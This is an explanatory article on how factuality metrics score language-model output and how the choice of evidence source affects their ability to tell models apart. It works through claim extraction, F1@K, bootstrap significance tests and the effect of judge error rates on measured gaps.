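# Does external evidence make factuality metrics better at telling language models apart?

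## How is factuality scored, and where does the evidence come from?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. It can answer questions, write biographies or summarise articles, and its output reads well whether or not it is true. A factuality metric measures how much of that output is true. Researchers use these metrics to rank models and to check whether a change in training has made a model more accurate, so a useful metric has to separate more accurate models from less accurate ones. This ability is called discriminative power.

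Every factuality metric checks text against human-written answers, documents supplied with the task, search results, or what a second language model learned in training. Two metrics can score the same answer differently just because they use different evidence.

### One answer, step by step

For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked language models for biographies and paid people to check them. One sentence in the biography of Ylona Garcia, a Filipino-Australian singer and actress, says she appeared in several television shows, including *ASAP* (whose full title it spells out), *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera*, and *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. That sentence can be treated as a complete short answer.

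The first step, extraction, breaks the answer into claims, each a short statement with one piece of information. The next step is to find evidence for each claim, in this case from the English Wikipedia. A judge then decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The judges here were people, but an automated metric uses a language model. The score is the average of the verdicts.

| Claim extracted from the sentence | Verdict |
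|---|---|
| Garcia has been in various TV shows | Supported |
| Garcia has been in ASAP | Supported |
| The letters ASAP stand for All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party | Supported |
| ASAP is a TV show | Supported |
| Garcia has been in *Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Annika PINTAsera* is a TV show | Irrelevant |
| Garcia has been in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show | Irrelevant |

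The two irrelevant claims only elaborate on claims that had already failed. "Not supported" is a weaker verdict than "false" because it includes both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. With T claims, of which S have support,

P = S / T

and the Garcia sentence scores 4/8, or 0.5. (The irrelevant claims stay in the total, as they do in Min and colleagues' published scores. Without them the figure would be 4/6, or 0.67.) A model's overall score is its average precision over all the prompts it answered, so refusals drop out.

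The definition assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they meet these conditions reasonably well. The example still fits the second assumption poorly, since the expansion of an acronym counts for as much as a role in a show. If someone extracted only the three named appearances, one of the three claims would be supported, and the same sentence would score 0.33 on the same evidence. How finely to split a sentence into claims is a matter of judgement. The people who revised the machine-made claims in that study split them further in 18 percent of cases and merged them in 34 percent.

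Precision also rewards a model for writing little. A biography with two safe facts scores 1.0. Recall would correct for this, but it needs a list of everything a good answer should contain, and for most questions no such list exists. Wei and colleagues, who built the metric SAFE in 2024, got around the problem with a fixed target: an answer has full recall once it contains K supported claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, give the formulas compactly:

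R_K = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2 · P · R_K / (P + R_K)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. It is zero when no claim has support.

For biographies, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, set K at 26, the median number of claims in the answers they collected. The Garcia sentence then has a recall of 4/26, or 0.15, and an F1@26 of 0.24, which is harsh for a single sentence. With K at 5, its recall is 0.8 and its F1@5 is 0.62.

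Raising K changes the metric from mostly measuring precision to mostly counting supported claims. As long as S is no larger than K, the formula reduces to 2S / (T + K), so a large K reduces the effect of T, and therefore of unsupported claims, on the score. If the model had not mentioned the two shows that failed, all four claims about them would disappear, and the score would rise from 0.62 to 0.89 at K = 5, but only from 0.24 to 0.27 at K = 26.

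Published scores show the same effect. *HalluLens* (2025) scores GPT-4 Turbo at 95.0 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that comparison, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 at K = 64. Song and colleagues found a gap of more than twelve points between two versions of GPT-3.5 and attributed it to length, since one wrote about nine sentences per answer and the other sixteen. When Amatya and colleagues rescored identical biographies from six models, the untrained base model's score fell from 0.44 at K = 5 to 0.33 at K = 29, though the six models' ranking did not change.

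There is no agreed way to choose K. SAFE based it on the answer lengths people prefer, Song and colleagues on the median number of extracted claims, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) on the median number of supported claims. *Beyond Precision* (2026) does not use a fixed K. Its method retrieves documents for the question, extracts a reference set of facts from them, and measures how many of those facts the answer covers.

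### Four places to look

Huang, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *UFO*, sort the possible evidence into four kinds:

- **Human-written evidence** is an answer or supporting text that people wrote or selected for that particular question, such as the lists of correct answers that accompany some question sets.
- **Supplied documents** come with the task. An article to summarise is one case, and the web pages a user opened while looking for an answer are another.
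- **Search results** are passages retrieved for each claim, either from the live web or from a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.
- **The judge's own knowledge** is whatever the judging model learned in training, used without any text to consult.

Human-written evidence and supplied documents are available only where someone has paid to collect them. A search engine or a judge's memory can be used to check any claim, but either may lack the answer.

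A true claim can have support in one source but not in another. ChatGPT wrote that Hibo Wardere, a Somali-born campaigner in London against female genital mutilation, had published a memoir, and gave its title. Min and colleagues recorded this correct claim as unsupported by Wikipedia, then found the book through Google Books. (Wikipedia's article on Wardere now mentions the memoir, so the same check might come out differently today.) The claim came from a sample of 30 unsupported claims about little-known people, three of which had support elsewhere on the web. A source's coverage is the share of true claims that it supports, and on this small sample Wikipedia's was good but incomplete.

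The details for the remaining sources are invented. Suppose a judge with no text to consult links the memoir to a different campaigner and marks the claim false. Suppose also that the reference answer covers only Wardere's childhood and her work in schools, while a newspaper interview supplied with the task mentions the book. The claim would then pass when checked against the web or the interview, and fail when checked against Wikipedia, the reference answer or the judge's memory.

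The judge's error in this illustration is made up, but judges do make this kind of error. Min and colleagues describe a judge that accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia lists him as a Canadian architect. Giving that judge retrieved passages did not correct the mistake.

Most claims that fail a factuality check do so because evidence is lacking, and few are contradicted. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google results. The results supported 176, contradicted 9, and were inconclusive for the other 135. Automated metrics usually merge the last two groups, so a true claim without retrieved support gets the same label as a false one, as Amatya and colleagues point out. A low score can therefore reflect an inaccurate model or a source that covers too little, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

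### True, or faithful to the document?

When a model is given a document, its answer can be judged for faithfulness as well as factuality, and the two are easy to confuse. An answer is factual if what it states is true, and faithful if it states only what the document states or implies. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) makes this distinction for machine-written summaries and divides unfaithful content, which it calls hallucination, into two types. Intrinsic hallucinations distort information in the document, and extrinsic ones add information that a reader could not infer from it.

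A summary can be factual but unfaithful to its source, for example if it mentions Wardere's memoir when the article describes only her school visits. It can also be faithful but wrong, if it repeats a date that the article misprinted. The two failures often occur together. The 2020 study found hallucinations in more than 70 percent of single-sentence summaries, and most of those hallucinations were also false.

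A metric that uses supplied documents as its evidence therefore measures faithfulness to those documents. It measures truth only to the extent that the documents are correct and complete for the question, and a model loses points for adding accurate background from outside them. That may be what the user wants from a summariser, but on a general question it penalises correct information.

*HalluLens* distinguishes whether an answer is true from whether it is consistent with the model's training data. Testing consistency requires a fixed reference collection, whereas a search engine is better for testing current truth, because the world changes after training ends. Min and colleagues always score answers relative to a named source that the user has decided to trust, rather than against absolute truth.

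### From FActScore to present practice

Human checking cost Min and colleagues about four dollars per biography, so they automated it. In the automated FActScore, a language model splits each sentence into claims, a retrieval program picks five passages from the subject's Wikipedia article, and the judge receives the passages and the claim with the question "True or False?". One variant also requires the claim to pass a statistical test, which hides each word in turn and estimates from Wikipedia text how likely that word is. Another variant leaves out the passages, so the judge relies only on its training.

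*FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) widened the range of evidence. For ordinary questions, ChatGPT extracts claims of at most 15 words, a language model writes two search queries for each, and the judge reasons over the snippets Google returns, then labels the claim true or false. For arithmetic, the tool runs the calculation in Python, and for citations, it looks up the title in Google Scholar. For computer code, the language model writes three test inputs and three solutions of its own, and the majority output serves as the correct one. This evidence comes from the judge's own knowledge, even though a computer executes the code.

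SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) extended the FActScore approach beyond biographies and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. FActScore checks every claim against one known article, so a claim like "his film credits include *The Game*" can be used as it stands. A search query for that claim would need the person's name, so SAFE first rewrites vague references. It then discards claims that don't bear on the question, and a language model issues search queries for each remaining claim and rates it against the results. The discarding step is unreliable. In five texts that Song and colleagues examined, it removed 11 percent of 211 claims, and more than half of those removed were relevant.

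Their own metric, VeriScore, also uses Google Search but extracts claims differently. It extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. It skips opinion, advice and fiction. The extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can resolve pronouns without a separate rewriting step. In 360 comparisons, human raters preferred SAFE's list of claims to VeriScore's only 26 times. VeriScore uses each claim as its own search query. The judge receives the titles, links and short snippets of up to ten results, and accepts the claim only if they support every part of it and contradict none.

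These four metrics date from 2023 and 2024, and the models that originally ran them are long out of date, but researchers still use the procedure. *Only Say What You Know* runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the judge, and Amatya and colleagues use VeriScore to compare five methods of training models to be more accurate. Researchers change the evidence source when it suits them. For example, *FactAlign* (2024) follows SAFE's procedure but replaces Google with a Wikipedia retriever to save money.

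Cost has driven most of the recent changes. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 on scoring 400 answers with commercial models. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reduces the work by training one small model to extract and verify all of an answer's claims in roughly a single pass, once it has the search results. FaStFact, one of the baselines in *ElementCheck* (2026), skips the search for claims on which the judge is confident. For the rest, it reads longer stretches of documents because snippets often contain too little information. *EAVer* (2026) uses an agent, a model that chooses its own next action. The agent groups related claims, decides from its confidence whether to search or rule directly, and saves what it finds to use on later claims. Such a metric no longer has a fixed source of evidence, since one claim in an answer may rest on the web and the next on the judge's memory.

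## What makes one metric more discriminative than another?

Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions and a factuality metric gives them average scores of 0.762 and 0.752. With a different 200 questions, the second model might have scored higher. A metric has high discriminative power if its results for pairs of models seldom depend on which questions were in the test. Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, developed ways to measure this between 2000 and 2007, and people who evaluate language models now use the same methods.

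### Origins in the testing of search engines

To compare search engines, researchers run them on a fixed set of queries, called topics, and people mark the documents that are relevant to each topic. A measure then scores each list of results. Precision at 30 is the share of the first 30 results that are relevant. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each relevant document's rank.

*Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2000) examined how often a measure leads to the wrong conclusion about which of two systems is better. Buckley and Voorhees compared the same pairs of systems over many variations of the query set and found that precision at 30 had about twice the error rate of average precision. They also confirmed a rule of thumb that an experiment needs at least 25 queries, and preferably 50.

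Average precision probably discriminates better than precision at 30 because it uses more of the ranking. Tetsuya Sakai (2014), in *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, gives the example of a relevant document that moves from rank 2 to rank 1, which raises its contribution to average precision from 0.5 to 1. Precision at 30 stays the same, since it changes only when a relevant document enters or leaves the first 30.

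Two years later Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, estimated how likely a conclusion is to reverse on a different set of topics of the same size. The error rates were higher than they had expected. Pal, Mitra and Kamps (2011), in *Evaluation Effort, Reliability and Reusability in XML Retrieval*, used the same approach with 78 systems that search for relevant passages inside documents. They compared pairs of systems on two sets of topics with no overlap and counted an error when each system won on one set by at least a chosen margin. With the most stable of their five measures, they needed about 70 topics to keep errors below 5 percent if any gap counted as a win, but only 25 if the gap had to be at least 10 percent. With the other four measures, 100 topics were too few when any gap counted.

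This approach, the swap method, needs two separate sets of topics, so a collection of 50 topics can only show how reliable a test with 25 would be. Sakai called the method "somewhat ad hoc" and in 2006 proposed a replacement that uses the whole collection.

### Resampling and p-values

The replacement relies on the bootstrap, a statistical technique that randomly draws n questions from the original n, allowing repeats, so some questions appear more than once and others are left out. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much an average score would vary with other questions of the same kind.

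Sakai used the bootstrap to compute a p-value for each pair of systems. This is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two systems were in fact equally good. When both systems have answered the same n questions, the test runs as follows:

1. For each question, subtract the second system's score from the first's. Call the average of these differences d and their standard deviation s.
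2. Compute t = d / (s / √n), which expresses the average difference in units of its own uncertainty.
3. Subtract d from every difference. The shifted differences average zero, as they would if the systems were equal, but vary from question to question as much as before.
4. Draw 1,000 resamples of the shifted differences and compute t for each.
5. The p-value is the share of resamples in which t is at least as far from zero as the observed t.

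Sakai originally defined a metric's discriminative power as the number of system pairs whose p-value falls below a threshold such as 0.05. In *Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests*, Sakai (2007) found that this count generally agreed with the results of the older methods. The bootstrap test also estimates how large a gap in scores must be to be significant.

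The number of system pairs a metric can tell apart depends on which systems are compared, because no metric can reliably separate systems that hardly differ. For *On Penalising Late Arrival of Relevant Documents in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2007), Sakai tested 15 systems (105 pairs), taking only one from each team because two systems from the same team can be nearly identical.

The choice of questions can also reverse which of two metrics is more discriminative. *New Metrics to Encourage Innovation and Diversity in Information Retrieval Approaches* (2023) reports how many pairs of systems differ significantly under each metric on several test collections. On TREC-5, precision at 100 separated 598 of 1,830 pairs, and average precision separated 541. On DLT20, precision at 100 separated only 61 of 2,016 pairs, while average precision separated 320. A metric that is more discriminative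 for one set of systems and questions may therefore not be for another.

### Many pairs at once

A 0.05 threshold counts a p-value of 0.049 as significant but not one of 0.051. In a 2014 lecture, Sakai recommends sorting the p-values for all pairs of systems and plotting them as a curve. One example covers 74 systems, or 2,701 pairs, on 50 topics. The closer a metric's curve lies to the origin, the more pairs have small p-values and the more discriminative the metric is.

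Testing many pairs separately also produces false discoveries. At a threshold of 0.05, each test of two equal systems has a 5 percent chance of finding a difference anyway. Over k independent tests, the chance of at least one such mistake is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

Comparing more models raises the chance of a false positive. If no models differ and each pair is tested at the 5 percent significance level, the chance of finding at least one significant difference is about 54 percent with six models (15 pairs) and over 99 percent with 15 models (105 pairs). These figures are approximate because pairs that share a model are not independent. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, a metric can appear to separate models that don't differ.

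The randomised version of Tukey's honestly significant difference (HSD) test corrects for this. The scores go into a table with a row for each question and a column for each model. The test shuffles the scores within each row, which assigns them to models at random, and records the gap between the highest and lowest column averages. After many shuffles, a pair's p-value is the share of shuffles in which this largest gap exceeded the pair's observed gap. Because every pair is compared with the largest gap among all the models, the probability of even one false discovery stays at or below the threshold, but the test finds fewer significant pairs. On a software page of NTCIR, a Japanese project for evaluating search systems, Sakai calls testing all pairs together in this way "more appropriate" than his earlier separate tests.

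### Minority rate and proportion of ties

Buckley and Voorhees's stability method measures how often resampled comparisons contradict one another and how often they are too close to decide, without using p-values. Huang and colleagues used a bootstrap version of it to compare evidence sources for factuality metrics. They cite Sakai and call the result discriminative power, but they do not count significant pairs.

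Their procedure fixes a tolerance f and then does the following for every pair of models:

1. Resample the first model's answer scores and average them. Do the same, separately, for the second model.
2. Multiply the larger average by f to get a margin.
3. If the gap between the averages is smaller than the margin, record a tie. Otherwise record a win for the model with the higher average.
4. Repeat 1,000 times.

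For each pair, the model with fewer wins is the minority. The minority rate is the total number of minority wins across all pairs divided by the total number of resamples, which is 1,000 times the number of pairs. The proportion of ties is the number of ties divided by the same total. Lower is better for both, but a larger f turns narrow wins into ties, so the minority rate usually falls as the proportion of ties rises. Huang and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure for f = 0, 0.01 and so on up to 0.20, and plot the two rates against each other. The metric whose curve lies closest to the bottom left corner is the most discriminative.

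Two models averaged 0.762 and 0.752 on 200 questions. If individual answer scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, the average of 200 answers has a standard error of 0.30 / √200, or 0.021. The gap between two separately resampled averages then has a standard error of 0.021 × √2, or 0.030, which is three times the gap of 0.010 between the models. At f = 0.05, the margin is about 0.05 × 0.762 = 0.038. If the resampled gaps follow a normal distribution and the margin stays at that value, about 77 percent of resamples are ties, 17.5 percent favour the first model and 5.5 percent favour the second.

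| f | Margin | Ties | First model wins | Second model wins (minority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 63% | 37% |
| 0.02 | 0.015 | 37% | 43% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.038 | 77% | 17.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.076 | 98% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

If the second model instead averages 0.610, another score from the same test, the gap is 0.152, five times the noise. At f = 0.05, fewer than one in 10,000 resamples is a tie, and the first model wins practically all the rest. Ties become common only at a very large tolerance. At f = 0.20, the margin is also about 0.152, so half of the resamples are ties.

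If only these three models were compared, the metric would have a minority rate of 1.8 percent and a proportion of ties of 26 percent at f = 0.05, with nearly all of both coming from the one close pair. These rates can therefore be used to compare two metrics only if both metrics scored the same models.

Because the relative margin grows with the scores, a lenient metric that adds the same amount to every score produces more ties, even though neither the gaps nor the noise has changed. At f = 0.05, scores of 0.50 and 0.46 count as a win because their gap of 0.04 exceeds the margin of 0.025. Scores of 0.95 and 0.91 have the same gap but count as a tie because the margin is now 0.0475. Such a shift doesn't affect Sakai's test.

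### Resampling the same questions for both models

Some questions are harder than others for every model. Suppose one model scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on three questions and another scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.0. The first leads by 0.1 on every question, so the gap stays at 0.1 when both models are scored on the same resampled questions. If the questions are resampled separately for each model, the first model's sample may include the hard question twice while the second's includes the easy one twice, which would put the second model ahead.

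Resampling the same questions for both models is known as pairing. For n questions, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation ρ between the two models' scores, the variance of the gap is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n

Resampling each model's scores separately treats ρ, the correlation between the two models' scores, as zero. With 200 questions, standard deviations of 0.30 and ρ = 0.5 (again an assumption), pairing reduces the standard error of the gap from 0.030 to 0.021. A gap of 0.05 between two models would then have a p-value of about 0.02 instead of 0.10.

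Huang and colleagues' published algorithm resamples each model separately, so it overstates the noise whenever the same questions are hard for different models. For the close pair above, pairing, which resamples the same questions for both models, would lower the minority share at f = 0.05 from 5.5 to 1.2 percent. It would also raise ties from 77 to 90 percent, because the gap of 0.010 would vary less and stay within the margin more often. Separate resampling hurts a metric most when its scores depend mostly on question difficulty, because pairing removes that variation.

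Separate resampling is the right choice if the models answered different questions. Sakai describes an unpaired test for this case, which pools the scores of both systems and draws two new groups from the pool to see how large a gap can arise by chance.

### Why a wide spread of scores is not enough

A metric is more discriminative when the gaps between models' scores are larger relative to the noise. Multiplying every score by two doubles both the gaps and the noise, so it separates the models no better. A metric can also gain spread and lose reliability. Suppose a metric marks each answer right or wrong, and two models average 0.60 and 0.40 on 200 questions. The gap of 0.20 is about four times the noise, while the earlier gap of 0.152, from a metric with finer scores, was five times the noise.

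Several recent measures for language-model benchmarks still rely on spread. *Benchmark^2* (2026) combines the relative spread of the scores with the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.02. This threshold stays the same regardless of the number of questions. On the 200-question test above, where the noise is 0.030, two equally good models would score more than 0.02 apart about half the time.

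Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested whether spread is useful without a measure of noise. They define signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores divided by the average score, and noise as the relative standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training). Developers often choose the training text for a large model by training small models on different collections of text and seeing which scores best. So Heineman and colleagues took 25 text collections and checked how often the ranking of small models on a benchmark matched the ranking of larger models trained on the same collections.

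The ratio of signal to noise predicted this agreement, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, although neither predicted it alone. HellaSwag had little noise, but its scores were too close together. Scores on ARC-Challenge were well spread but noisy, and the accuracy of models with a billion parameters varied over a range of 1.7 percent within the last 30 checkpoints.

This noise comes from training, whereas the bootstrap measures noise from the choice of questions. A benchmark with a good signal-to-noise ratio may still have too few questions to separate two finished models, so comparing factuality metrics on finished models requires the bootstrap.

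*PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, uses the bootstrap to compare 42 models. It resamples the same test items for every model and counts a pair as separated when the confidence interval for their difference in score excludes zero. Its score separates 97.0 percent of the 861 pairs, while earlier benchmarks each separate between 44 and 80 percent. The advantage remains when the benchmarks are compared on equal numbers of items, so it doesn't come only from having a longer test.

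Many questions in a test may not help tell models apart. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines 406 questions on Indian financial regulation. Twelve models all answered 143 of them correctly and all failed another 5, so 36.5 percent of the questions separated no pair of models. A question that k of the twelve models answer correctly separates k(12 − k) of the 66 pairs, which is at most 36. Likewise, if a factuality metric's evidence leads it to give every model the same score on a question, that question cannot help rank them.

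### Consistent results can still be wrong

Discriminative power measures a metric's consistency. The minority rate treats the majority of resamples as correct without comparing them with anything outside the metric, and a low p-value shows only that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance. As Sakai acknowledges, neither method can show that a metric measures the right thing. That property is called validity, and a factuality metric has it when the differences it finds are real differences in factual accuracy.

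A metric could have excellent discriminative power and no validity. On the 200 questions in the worked example, the model that scored 0.762 averaged 398 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, and the one that scored 0.752 averaged 137. A metric that only counted tokens would probably separate the two in almost every resample, but it wouldn't measure whether their answers were true. A factuality metric could gain some of its discriminative power in the same way if it favours long answers, or answers on subjects its evidence covers well.

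A significant difference can also be real but too small to matter. With separate resampling and a standard deviation of 0.30, about 6,900 questions would make the gap of 0.010 significant at the 0.05 level, but few users would notice it.

One further check is rank correlation, which compares a metric's ranking of models with a ranking from an established metric. The usual statistic is Kendall's tau. For m models,

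τ = (C − D) / (m(m − 1) / 2)

where C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings −1. If two rankings of six models differ only in one neighbouring pair, τ is (14 − 1) / 15, or 0.87.

Sakai points out that this check is imperfect too. A very low correlation means that something is wrong with either the new metric or the old one, and a very high one suggests that the new metric is unnecessary. An overall correlation can also hide disagreement among the best systems, which are usually the ones people most want to tell apart. Pal and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers reduced the number of documents that people judged. Spearman's rank correlation, a similar statistic, was 0.97 between the old and new rankings of all systems, but −0.03 for the ten best.

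Agreement with human judgement is more direct evidence that a metric is valid. In search research, people choose the better of two outputs, and the metric is right if it scores that output higher. Sakai notes that such studies often use paid online workers, who have no real need for the information, but still considers the studies a good complement to discriminative power. Preference is a weak standard for factuality because a reader may prefer a fluent falsehood. People would have to check the claims, as Min and colleagues paid them to do for biographies.

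Human judges also sometimes find two outputs equally good, and a metric that always ranks one above the other gets those cases wrong. *Ties Matter* (2023) therefore scores a metric on all three possible outcomes for a pair, including a tie. It separately reports how often the metric's ties match human ties and how often the metric ranks the remaining pairs correctly.

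## Why would the evidence source affect how well models are separated?

A judge rejects some true claims, often because the evidence doesn't mention them, and accepts some false ones. The evidence source affects how often it makes each mistake. Both mistakes bring the scores of better and worse models closer together, so it takes more questions to tell the models apart. If the judge makes more mistakes on one model's claims than on another's, it can also rank the two models wrongly.

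### How judging errors shrink the gap

Let a be the probability that the judge accepts a true claim, and b the probability that it accepts a false one. If a share p of a model's claims is true, its expected score is

score = a·p + b·(1 − p) = b + (a − b)·p

If two models have the same a and b, then b cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

measured gap = (a − b) × true gap

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for any judge that assesses outputs one at a time. The factor a − b is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing that is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for random guessing.

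Suppose two models have true precisions of 0.80 and 0.70. A broad source contains so much text that the judge finds support for nearly every true claim and apparent support for many false ones. A narrow source rarely misleads the judge but lacks half of the true claims. The values of a and b below are invented.

| | Perfect judging | Broad source | Narrow source |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (true claims accepted) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
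| b (false claims accepted) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Better model's score | 0.800 | 0.820 | 0.410 |
| Worse model's score | 0.700 | 0.755 | 0.365 |
| Measured gap | 0.100 | 0.065 | 0.045 |
| Claims needed per model | about 140 | about 300 | about 900 |

The last row gives the number of claims at which the gap equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance at the 0.05 level. For scores s₁ and s₂, and treating claims as independent, it is

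n = 1.96² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

With this many claims, only about half of tests would reach significance. An 80 percent chance of significance requires roughly twice as many claims, about 600 and 1,800.

The narrow source needs three times as many claims as the broad one for two reasons. Its gap is smaller, which alone doubles the number. Its scores are also closer to 0.5, where yes-or-no verdicts vary most. A source with a = 0.95 and b = 0.50 would shrink the gap by the same amount but need only about 510 claims. When most of the models' claims are true, missing evidence therefore increases the number of claims needed more than a lenient judge does.

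Even so, a − b is useful for choosing a judge. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases in which someone picks one of three judges to compare five models. In 75 percent of cases, the judge with the highest a − b on a set of labelled examples was also the one that ranked the models best, compared with 67.5 percent for the judge with the highest ordinary accuracy.

The broad source needs fewer claims to reach significance, but Huang and colleagues' tie margin can reverse the comparison between the two sources because it grows with the scores. At a tolerance of 0.10 and with enough questions to remove the noise, the broad source's gap of 0.065 counts as a tie because it is below the margin of 0.082, while the narrow source's gap of 0.045 counts as a win because it is above the margin of 0.041.

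### What determines a and b

A source's coverage limits a, the share of true claims that the judge accepts. Suppose a source covers half of all true claims, and the judge accepts 95 percent of the covered claims and 5 percent of the others. Then a = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.50, the same as for the narrow source. Full coverage would raise a to 0.95, and only a better judge could raise it further.

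*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) measured how often five judges accepted supported claims (a) and unsupported claims (b), using 11 collections of claims that people had checked against documents. The average a − b was 0.52 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.55 for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a smaller specialised model. These were the two best judges, and their scores would show about half of the true gap between two models. On the ExpertQA collection, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68 percent of the supported claims and 47 percent of the unsupported ones, so its scores there would show only about a fifth of the gap.

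How the evidence is presented to the judge also matters. When Godbole and Jia split long documents into chunks and had Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B check a claim against each chunk separately, the model accepted fewer supported claims and fewer unsupported ones. Some claims combine facts from distant parts of a document, so no single chunk supports them. The judges also relied on shared wording. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that reused many of the document's phrases. A larger source may therefore increase b because it has more text that resembles a false claim.

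### Claims from the same answer

The figures of 300 and 900 claims are calculated as if each claim were independent, but claims from the same answer are not, because they share a subject. If Wikipedia has no article on the person in a biography, the judge may reject all 30 of the biography's claims, which provides little more information than a single rejection.

Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims in GPT-4o's biographies, and almost none between claims further apart. But the study measured each claim against the average error rate of its own answer, so these correlations leave out the larger source of dependence, which is that some answers contain far more errors than others.

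If claims in the same answer are perfectly correlated, each answer counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains for groups of related questions. If they are uncorrelated, every claim counts separately. For answers with m claims each and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the number of claims needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 30 claims per answer and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 3.9. The broad source then needs about 1,200 claims per model and the narrow source about 3,500.

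Gaps in coverage can make the correlation between claims in the same answer much stronger. Suppose the narrow source covers half of the subjects fully and has nothing on the rest. Its a is still 0.50, but all the claims in an answer now pass or fail together. If claims were independent, 30 answers of 30 claims each would be enough. With whole subjects missing, the test needs about 450 answers per model if it resamples the two models separately.

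With paired resampling, about 20 answers are enough, because a missing article lowers both models' scores. A real test would need more, since this calculation assumes that questions differ only in coverage. It also relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for fewer than a few hundred data points. But the difference between 450 and 20 answers is large enough that Huang and colleagues' separate resampling can make a source with patchy coverage look much less discriminative than it is.

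### When the errors differ between models

So far, a and b have been the same for both models. Suppose instead that the better model includes more obscure details, which the narrow source often lacks. The judge accepts 50 percent of the better model's true claims and 60 percent of the worse model's, while b is 0.05 for both. The scores are then

- better model: 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.410
- worse model: 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.435

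The worse model now scores higher. With about 3,000 independent claims per model, the difference is statistically significant, and adding more questions only makes the wrong ranking more consistent. Such a metric would have high discriminative power but low validity.

With the narrow source, the order reverses once the judge accepts more than about 56 percent of the worse model's true claims. With the broad source, no difference in a could reverse the order, because the judge would have to accept more than 100 percent of those claims. Good coverage therefore widens the gap and makes the ranking less sensitive to differences in a. Differences in b can still reverse the order. If the judge accepted 52 percent of the worse model's false claims instead of 30 percent, the worse model would score higher even with the broad source.

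Zhao and colleagues found one such detail in a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The biography names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, whose name appears in Wikipedia's article on the film but not in its article on Flaherty.

Writing style can have the same effect even when the evidence is complete. Godbole and Jia found that judges rejected supported claims more often when the claims heavily paraphrased the document, so a model that copies phrases has an advantage over one that rewords them. On one set of news summaries, the GPT-4 Turbo judge overestimated the room for improvement by 7.3 percentage points for small models and 0.8 points for large ones.

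Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that an LLM judge reversed the ranking of two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice biology questions, and Mistral Large judged their reasoning without seeing the final answer or any reference. Gemma was more accurate, at 0.766 against 0.718. But the judge accepted only 75 percent of Gemma's correct responses and 99 percent of Qwen's, so Gemma scored 0.699 and Qwen 0.826. Gemma's true lead of 0.048 became a deficit of 0.127 (95 percent confidence interval −0.173 to −0.079). A different judge produced a similar deficit of 0.115. These judges had no external evidence, so missing documents did not cause their errors, but the formula applies whatever their cause.

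Reversals of this kind may be uncommon. Godbole and Jia used eight datasets with six systems each to check whether judges found significant differences between the same pairs of systems as human labels did. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about 26 percent of pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B about 20 percent, either missing a significant difference in the human labels or finding one that the labels did not support. Neither judge found a significant difference in the opposite direction from the human labels. But most pairs had no significant difference in the human labels, so there were few opportunities for a reversal.

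### Can a correction restore the ranking?

If a and b are known, rearranging the formula gives the true precision:

p = (score − b) / (a − b)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends applying this correction to judge scores and estimating a and b from human-labelled examples. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

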